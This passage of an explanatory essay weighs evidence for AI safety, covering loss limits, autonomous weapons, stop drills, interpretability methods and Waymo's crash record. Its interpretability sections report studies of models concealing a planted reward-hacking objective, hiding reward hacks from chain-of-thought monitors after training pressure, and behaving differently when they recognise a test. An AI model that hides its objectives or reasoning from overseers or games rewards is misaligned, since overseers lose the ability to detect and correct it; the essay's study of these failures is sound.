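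A limit responds only to what it measures. Knight's trading did not trigger the market-wide circuit breakers because the index as a whole did not fall anywhere near 7 percent. Knight needed a limit on its own positions that would automatically stop the router. At the average rate of loss, a $10 million loss limit would have stopped the router in about a minute, while staff were still trying to find out what was happening.

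Another option is to limit where a system operates. A driverless shuttle that keeps to one campus at 15 kilometres an hour will encounter fewer unexpected situations than a car that can go anywhere, and its slow speed gives people more time to get out of the way. The operator can inspect the whole route. To show that the limit works, the operator needs to test whether the shuttle stays inside the boundary when its position sensor fails, and what it does when roadworks block the route.

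Limits set in advance also become out of date. The circuit breakers apply to a quantity that exchanges can measure every second, but a commander who approves an attack on a building at noon may not know who enters it at one o'clock.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons is over whether limits set in advance are enough. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. US policy relies heavily on indirect control. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing of the hardware and software, and training for users.

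The US government avoids the word "control" here because it could imply constant human input. Its delegation to an international expert group argued that an operator can control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if they approve its recommendations by reflex. It added that automation can carry out human judgement. The directive does include some direct control. If a weapon can't complete an attack as its operator intended, it should end the attack or seek further instructions.

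The case for letting a system act without human approval is strongest for defence against incoming missiles. If a missile will hit a ship in ten seconds and a sailor needs fifteen to assess it, the sailor's approval would come too late. The crew can still decide in advance when to switch on the automatic defence and which directions it covers. Few civilian craft on the open sea travel as fast as a missile, so the system is less likely to mistake one for a target.

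Opponents of autonomous weapons fear that people will lose control over decisions about life and death. Leading researchers in robotics and AI have urged the United Nations to ban these weapons, and Firlej and Taeihagh report that most countries have distanced themselves from developing or using them. In a town, a soldier may surrender or a family may enter the target area after the commander has set the limits. The weapon has to detect such changes because nobody is making a new decision. Testing would have to show that it detects them reliably, in conditions that an enemy will try to make confusing.

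Some opponents would object even to a weapon that passed every such test, because they think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person. Evidence about speed or accuracy can't resolve that objection.

The two sides could still agree on many cases. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and situations of use, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention. A missile defence system on a warship could meet these requirements, but a drone that searches a city for men with rifles could not.

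The same US government has a different policy on cars. Its transport department's 2018 guidance no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needs a human driver, although some states still required one. Firlej and Taeihagh attribute much of the contrast to what people hope or fear from each technology. The technologies also differ in practice, because a car can often slow down and stop when the situation is unclear, whereas nobody can reverse a missile defence decision after the interceptor has hit something.

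### What a claim about stopping should report

If a company says it can stop its AI agents within 35 seconds, a buyer should first ask when those 35 seconds begin. The company can measure the whole interval by planting harmless faults during ordinary work and timing each one from its start until the agent stops. It should report the average time, the slowest times and how many faults nobody noticed, because leaving the missed faults out of the average would make the response look faster than it is.

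The company also needs to report its drills. Twenty successful stops out of twenty show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent. Some drills should take place at night, when fewer staff are available, and with part of the stopping system disabled. OpenAI, for instance, could test the protection against a Control Room failure by switching Control Room off during a harmless job and checking that the model stops. Testers should also check that an agent complies with a stop order when it could ignore or evade the order.

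Stopping a model's output may not stop actions it has already started. An agent could, for example, have launched a program on another computer, sent an email or placed an order. A log of when the model last produced text would not include these actions. During a drill, the company should track each action until it finishes or someone cancels it, and report how long that takes.

Whether a stop is safe also depends on the state it leaves the system in. Cutting the power to a warehouse robot may be fine if it is on the floor, but not if it is holding a heavy box above someone's head. A car that stops immediately in the fast lane may cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. When Knight's router finally stopped, the firm still had several billion dollars in unwanted positions, which it had to close while share prices were moving.

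## Explanations and studies of a model's internals

Knight Capital's staff acted on a wrong explanation of their losses. They apparently blamed the new code and removed it from the servers where it was working, which made the losses worse, as anyone who understood the router could have predicted.

Predicting the effect of a change is a demanding test of an explanation, and people often settle for easier ones. Evidence that an explanation is right comes in roughly five strengths, from weakest to strongest:

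1. It sounds right to people who know the subject.
2. It fits the outputs the system has already produced.
3. It predicts outputs on new inputs.
4. Changing the internal part that it names changes the system's behaviour as it predicts.
5. It leads investigators to a fault that they did not know was there.

The tests are ordered by how easily a wrong explanation could pass them. For example, the explanation that the wolf program relies on muzzles and ears passes the first two tests but fails the third.

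### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of drawing these maps. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that showed what the classifier had learned should change completely. The maps from some methods did, but those from others, including guided backpropagation, barely changed and still outlined the object in the photograph.

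Those methods behaved much like an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained network. They might outline a tumour neatly even if the network had not found it, though a doctor who saw the outline would naturally think it had.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that newer methods have also produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from a model's internal signals, and sparse autoencoders, extra networks that split those signals into "features", each meant to stand for one concept. Even some causal analyses have this problem.

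The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. The same can happen with a neural network. If an analyst checks 10,000 neurons with a test that gives a false alarm one time in a hundred, about 100 of them will seem to detect wolves even if the network's training data contained no wolves.

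Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. A randomised network is one possible comparison. If a method finds 40 wolf neurons in the trained network and 38 in a randomised copy, the result is almost no evidence that the trained network has learned about wolves.

Passing this check shows that an explanation depends on what the network has learned, but the explanation may still describe it wrongly.

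### Several explanations that fit

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two people explain it differently:

$$\text{output} = (a \text{ or } b) - (a \text{ and } b)$$

$$\text{output} = (a \text{ and not } b) + (b \text{ and not } a)$$

Both explanations give the right output for all four possible pairs of inputs, so testing outputs can't show which one describes the network. But only the first explanation includes a step that detects when both inputs are 1. If that explanation is right, some internal signal should respond only in that case.

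Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this distinction to define a faithful explanation. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.) An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is faithful in their stronger sense only if its intermediate steps also closely match the model's signals at each layer.

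Studying a network's internals may still leave several possible explanations of how it works. In another 2025 paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions like the one above. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The researchers found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the same causal tests.

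Researchers have also produced conflicting explanations without setting out to. Two groups studied networks that had learned the same mathematical task, and each published what looked like a valid account of the mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that the two mechanisms are inconsistent with each other.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If two accounts of a braking system both predict that it will brake for a child in any light or weather, a safety reviewer may not need to choose between them, but does need to if their predictions differ for rain.

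Ayonrinde and Jaburi look to the philosophy of science for ways to choose between explanations. A valid one must make predictions that could turn out false, and it must trace a step-by-step causal chain inside the model. They then give most weight to three qualities:

- *Fruitfulness* is how well the explanation predicts data that nobody had when they wrote it.
- *Simplicity* can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
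- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would improve the balance between its fit and its complexity.

They write that balance as

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures the complexity of explanation $E$. Someone who believes in the muzzle explanation could add "except for huskies in snow", and then "except for wolves on grass". Each exception improves the fit to the data but makes the explanation longer. "It looks for snow" covers all of these cases without exceptions.

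They found that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws about networks, and whether one explanation can connect many observations. They found compact proofs the most promising approach. These use an explanation of a network to prove how well the network performs. A better explanation gives a shorter proof because it reduces the need to check inputs one by one.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

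*Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates explanations by experiment. An AI agent, called the predictor, tries to work out how a language model will behave when part of its input changes. Researchers measure how much better the predictor does with an interpretability tool than without it.

The comparison matters because many of these predictions are easy. If a model gives the same answer after 90 percent of changes, always predicting "no change" is correct 90 percent of the time. A tool with 92 percent accuracy can therefore seem impressive even though it adds only 2 percentage points.

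Accurate predictions are direct evidence of understanding, but only for the kinds of change tested in the experiment. An explanation might predict how a model responds to a reworded question but not what it will do with access to a bank account.

Other benchmarks test interpretability methods, and some use artificial models built to carry out a known algorithm. These models act as positive controls, because researchers can check an explanation against that algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that existing benchmarks cover particular methods or artificial tasks, which makes methods hard to compare across a wide range of problems.

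### Changing a part of the network

If an explanation of part of a network is correct, changing that part should change the output in a predictable way. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) tested this in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy. Their method scores how strongly each neuron counts for or against each digit.

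In one test, researchers took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and reversed their signals. The network should then have stopped recognising the digit, and it did in every case for all digits except 1. But simply damaging the network could have had the same effect, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

They also ran a harder test, trying to make the network classify images as a chosen wrong digit. This worked about 60 percent of the time for most digits and less often for 3, 4 and 9. If random damage made the network mistake images for each of the nine other digits equally often, it would produce the chosen one only 11 percent of the time. The 60 percent success rate is therefore much better evidence for the explanation than the 100 percent rate in the easier test.

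In *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic researchers Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test on a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would give. That score alone can't show whether the model had lost track of the right answers or was withholding them.

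The researchers traced the errors to a feature associated with refusal. It interacted with signs of harm in the prompt and stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. When they suppressed this one feature, accuracy rose to 93 percent. Suppressing a signal doesn't teach the model any facts, so it must still have had the information it needed to answer. The 7 percent that it still got wrong suggests that the explanation is incomplete. (Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.)

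Changing a model's internals can also expose a fault that ordinary tests miss. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases when researchers partly suppressed the internal signal that appeared when it recognised a test. This is strong evidence that the original test result was misleading, but weaker evidence that the model would misbehave 8 percent of the time in real use, because the suppression was only partial and suppressing a signal can have side effects. Testing random changes of the same size would help to show how much of the misbehaviour came from disturbing the model in general rather than from suppressing that signal.

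### Searching for a planted objective

In an auditing exercise, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model and others try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to give answers that would get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. The training included invented documents describing quirks of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these quirks, even when doing so made its answers worse, and to conceal its objective.

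Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Access made a difference, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter on safety papers. One successful team couldn't use sparse autoencoders, but it had the training data and could write the start of the model's answers. The team began an answer with what looked like private notes on what not to mention, and the model filled in the rest. The team that failed could only send messages and read replies, as an ordinary customer would.

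The exercise is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective of this kind when they have enough access. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would. All three teams with more access succeeded, but even if they all had the same chance of success, that result is consistent with a chance as low as 37 percent. The teams also consisted of different people, so skill may explain some of the difference in their results. Every team examined a model that had a hidden objective, so estimating how often auditors see one that isn't there would require including some normal models.

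Researchers who knew the answer later compared eight techniques. Searching the training data and examining the features from sparse autoencoders worked best, but keyword searches required knowing what to look for. Auditors of a new model may not know this, and outsiders rarely have the training data.

Other researchers have since used the exercise to evaluate tools, by comparing how well an AI auditor does with and without them. *Would this change your answer?* cautions that results can vary a lot with how the researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether tools that find implanted behaviours will also find ones that arise naturally.

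Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing neurons before and after extra training helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with planted faults. They also examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. These models score worse on questions about hacking, but with most of the methods tested, the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than removed. If anyone can download a model's weights, someone may find a way to bring hidden knowledge back.

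This result is closer to what a safety reviewer wants from studying a model's internals than a success in an auditing exercise is, because nobody had planted the fault.

### What a model writes about its reasoning

A model's chain of thought is easy to read and often useful, but it can leave out something that affected the answer.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If a model switches to D when the cue is present, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence in 59 percent of such cases, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without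 that training. R1's reasoning was far more informative, but it still left out the cue in about two cases in five.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Reward hacks are shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

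Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring those words would have thought that the problem was going away. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned also rose, which made its silence much weaker evidence:

| | Start of training | End of training |
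|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Most hacks a reader of the reasoning could catch | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Highest likelihood ratio of reasoning that mentions no hack | 8.9 | 2.7 |

The last row compares honest solutions with hacks, assuming that reasoning about an honest solution never mentions hacking. At the start, reasoning that didn't mention hacking was up to nine times as probable for an honest solution as for a hack. By the end, it was less than three times as probable.

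In a comparison run where the process that scored the model could not see its reasoning, Google found that open mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking openly. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is still strong evidence when it openly admits to cheating. If a model writes that it will make the program recognise the test cases and print the expected answers, a reviewer has good reason to look at the program. Reasoning that looks innocent is harder to rely on, and this problem may be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's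 reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Signals inside a model might reveal what its written reasoning omits. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it as the model works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a buyer should ask for the probes' false alarm rate and detection rate, including a separate detection rate for hacks the reasoning doesn't mention. A monitor that catches only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would add little to reading it.

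### Translating internal signals into text

Anthropic has been developing a tool that turns a model's internal signals into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. One reads a list of numbers from inside the target model and describes it in words. The other sees only the words and tries to recover the numbers:

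$$\text{numbers} \rightarrow \text{description} \rightarrow \text{recovered numbers}$$

Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. This is a bit like one person describing a photograph over the phone while another paints it. If the painting resembles the photograph, the description must have carried a lot of information.

But a description can carry the information and still contain false statements. The painter might ignore a mistaken remark about the weather, or the two people might have agreed on a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the training doesn't explicitly reward understandable or faithful descriptions. They still found that descriptions became more informative during training, for example by revealing a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

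Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet. According to a description of its internal state, the model plans to end the line with "rabbit" before it gets there. A researcher could check this by changing "rabbit" to another word in the description, converting the edited description back into numbers, putting those into the model, and seeing whether the rhyme changes too. Without such a check, the description is only a plausible explanation that fits the output.

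The tool has helped with audits. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 before release, researchers used the tool's descriptions to find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. They confirmed these cases by other methods. In an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors did better with the tool than without it. They could sometimes succeed without the model's training data, which the successful Marks team had relied on.

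In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach warns that the tool's descriptions can include false claims and can depend on which layer of the model is examined, so auditors need independent evidence before they report a finding. Dubach also worries that developers might reward a model for having harmless-looking descriptions. The model could then learn to produce internal signals that translate into such descriptions, which would repeat the mistake in Google's training run, this time in the model's internals.

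Other tools for reading internal signals have their own errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents. They found that noisy data had corrupted some of its averages, and they improved it. An auditor who relied on the older version could have mistaken a flaw in the tool for a fact about the model.

### How much people can hope to understand

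Much of this research rests on the hope that a network which works well on new cases has learned something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the principle of explanatory optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. A few networks seem to have learned algorithms that researchers could recover. But a network might instead rely on thousands of rules of thumb, each easy to describe but together too many for anyone to keep in mind.

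Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on complete explanations. Its long-term aim was to fully understand a network's mechanisms by splitting it into parts and describing how they interact. This had proved difficult, and models were already misbehaving in ways that needed investigation. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, when Nanda and colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results.

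Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools on its deployed models, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the evidence above, in which internal methods found several real faults but nobody could say what share of all faults they would find. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

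In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying neurons directly. A famous neuron in an early image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and many people concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames weak tools and fixable problems in that network's design. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step towards predicting what billions of them will do together.

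A team may stop trying to explain a whole network because the work is too slow to help with the next model, so a shift to more practical research doesn't show that networks can't be understood. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described working out how models operate as a task of overriding importance. But employing a team to work on this isn't evidence that a company understands its model.

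### Whether safety needs understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model without an explanation to an oracle. People can reasonably believe an oracle that has usually been right, but they are relying on its record, not on anything in the prophecy. The philosopher Alex John London thinks such a record can be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

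London also argues that a persuasive theory can do harm when it takes the place of a trial. For example, doctors once gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often preceded a fatal one. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But when a large American trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

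Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objects to building an opaque model and then adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always agreed with the opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

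Rudin also argues that people usually don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant in the United States will reoffend. On data from Florida, a list of three rules using only age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules may still be unfair, but a defendant can read them and point out an error in the data, such as a wrong age.

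London and Rudin disagree less about evidence than their conclusions suggest, because London would not accept a model just for scoring well on its developer's data. He wants rigorous tests of its accuracy in its intended use. Epic's first sepsis model would have failed that requirement when outside hospitals tested it. It might have failed Rudin's sooner, because a clinician who could read the whole formula might have noticed that it relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

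London's standard works well for systems like the program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, where the harm is common enough to measure. It works much less well when the harm is too rare for any trial to measure, or when the system might behave differently after the trial. In those cases, studying the model's internals can provide evidence that more testing can't.

Rudin's solution isn't available for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can write a short list of rules that does the same job. Developers have to rely on tests and partial explanations of the model's internals, and the explanations need checking as carefully as the tests.

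For narrower systems that help decide on loans, bail or treatment, Rudin suggests requiring anyone who sells an opaque model to also report how accurate the best interpretable models are. If a bank learns that the opaque model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a one-page scorecard makes 52, it can decide whether avoiding two errors justifies using a model it can't interpret.

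## Records of systems in use

Companies often defend an AI system by pointing out that it has run for years with little trouble. Such field data can be better evidence than any test, because the system runs under conditions that no tester thought of, and the real damage its failures do shows which errors matter.

To turn a record into a failure rate, someone has to count the exposure, such as miles driven or patients seen. Judging that rate requires a comparison group that faced similar conditions. People also have to report the failures. The system has to stay the same too, because otherwise the record describes an earlier version. Driverless cars come closer to meeting these requirements than most AI systems, partly because US regulators make operators report crashes.

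### 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The human rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. For cars that have had no fatal crashes, this rate gives the 275 million miles mentioned earlier, at 95 percent confidence:

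$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred self-driving cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons with human drivers would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale.

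Lorenzo Strigini, who had studied the same problem in aircraft software, defended this conclusion in an email that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He also pointed out that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it do not change.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a taxi service without drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers, and its figures imply roughly these totals:

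| Crashes in which | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was hurt | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Someone was seriously hurt or killed | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The Waymo column comes from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The human column comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, and it covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city.

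NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raised its injury-crash figure for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo made no such correction for crashes that deployed airbags or caused serious injuries, so those two comparisons probably understate the reductions slightly.

With 183 crashes, the margin of error from chance puts the 82 percent reduction between about 79 and 85 percent. Bias in the comparison is a bigger worry. But the human injury figure would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers, and nobody has suggested an error that large.

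The result for one city can be much weaker than it looks. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in three of its areas, meaning that it had none. The table shows how likely that would be if its cars were only as safe as human drivers:

| Area | Miles | Serious crashes expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

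### What outsiders make of it

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent overall but only 35 percent in San Francisco.

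IIHS still relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. Insurance claims are a useful check because the other party usually files them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Against people driving the newest cars, with modern safety features, the reduction was 90 percent. (The reinsurer Swiss Re led this work with Waymo's collaboration.)

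Other researchers are less convinced that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Henry Liu, who runs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controls what it shares (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Waymo replied that its data are online. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, in *The Argument*, sides with the company but quotes a supporter who wished outsiders had done more of the analysis, some of which IIHS has since done.

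Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect for driverless cars from several companies. In fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt 28 percent of the time with driverless cars and 66 percent of the time with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with a passenger raised the 28 percent to 44 percent, which closed about two-fifths of the gap.

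Empty cars can't explain all of Waymo's result, though. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments were also down by 82 percent.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that Waymo's staff sometimes help the cars remotely, and that nobody outside the company knows how much. If so, Waymo's record is evidence about the cars and the remote staff together. That may not matter to a passenger, but if a company halved its remote staff, its earlier record would not cover the system it was now running.

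The evidence is very strong that Waymo's service has caused fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where it operates. The comparison group is everyone who drives there, including drunk and exhausted people. Nobody has enough data to say how the cars compare with sober, attentive drivers.

### Why deaths are harder

Over the 271 million miles Waymo drove, human drivers would have been in about 1,024 injury crashes. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, those drivers would have had only about three deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would therefore fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard.

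Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by January 2026, though the cars were not directly responsible for either. With two deaths instead of none, meeting the same standard requires about 580 million miles of driving.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles in Waymo's September 2025 figures by the two deaths and got fewer miles per death than the roughly 80 million that American drivers average. But two deaths are too few for a useful rate, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a seventh of the human one to more than four times it. The comparison is also a little unfair to Waymo. If two cars collide and one person dies, both cars have been in a fatal crash, but the national figure counts only one death for the miles that both have driven.

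Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it doesn't have enough miles yet, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries. The 95 percent reduction in that category makes it likely that the cars also cause fewer deaths, since deaths and serious injuries usually have similar causes. The figure could mislead if something about driverless taxis made serious crashes deadlier. For example, Liu suggests that passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts.

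### A good average and a bad situation

On 11 November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The authorities called them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers deliberately hold traffic back (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second freeway pause of the year.

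Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict the 82 percent figure. Including freeways might not have revealed the problem either. Fortune reports that, according to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in a count of injury crashes.

A very dangerous situation can also have little effect on an average if it is rare. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes through a construction zone, and that the cars cause injuries there 100 times as often as human drivers do on an average mile. Despite the serious danger to road workers, this would add only about 0.04 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's present 0.67, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 81 percent.

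Waymo also had to recall cars in December 2025 for driving past stopped school buses. Another recall, in June 2026, covered nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

Cars that share software can also fail together. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and jammed major intersections. One human driver's confusion at a dark traffic light doesn't spread to hundreds of other cars. A rate of crashes per mile doesn't include the harm from many cars stopping at once, such as a delayed ambulance.

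### After an update

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because new software could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Cummings suspects that a flawed update caused the school bus problem. Waymo hasn't directly addressed this suspicion, but says it tests every major update rigorously.

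Waymo could restart its mile count for a new version and still gather evidence about injuries surprisingly quickly. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the next three months. Over the distance they cover in two weeks at that pace, human drivers would have about 29 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, would have about 5. A new version that was no better than a human driver would almost never have so few. Evidence about deaths would take longer, because the company would have to run one version for more than 16 months without a fatal crash to reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

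An older version's record still counts for something, because most of the software usually carries over. A company can also use the history of its updates as evidence. If it has made 50 major updates and none has caused a serious new fault, the chance that the next one will is probably below about 6 percent. (This treats the updates as similar, and a complete rewrite is unlike a new map.)

For general-purpose AI models, a predecessor's record is usually much weaker evidence. A new model may differ from the old one in almost everything it does, and people give a more capable model harder jobs and more access to their files and accounts. For example, if an assistant that could only draft emails ran for a year without a serious accident, that is little evidence that a successor that can also send them is safe.

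### When nobody counts the exposure

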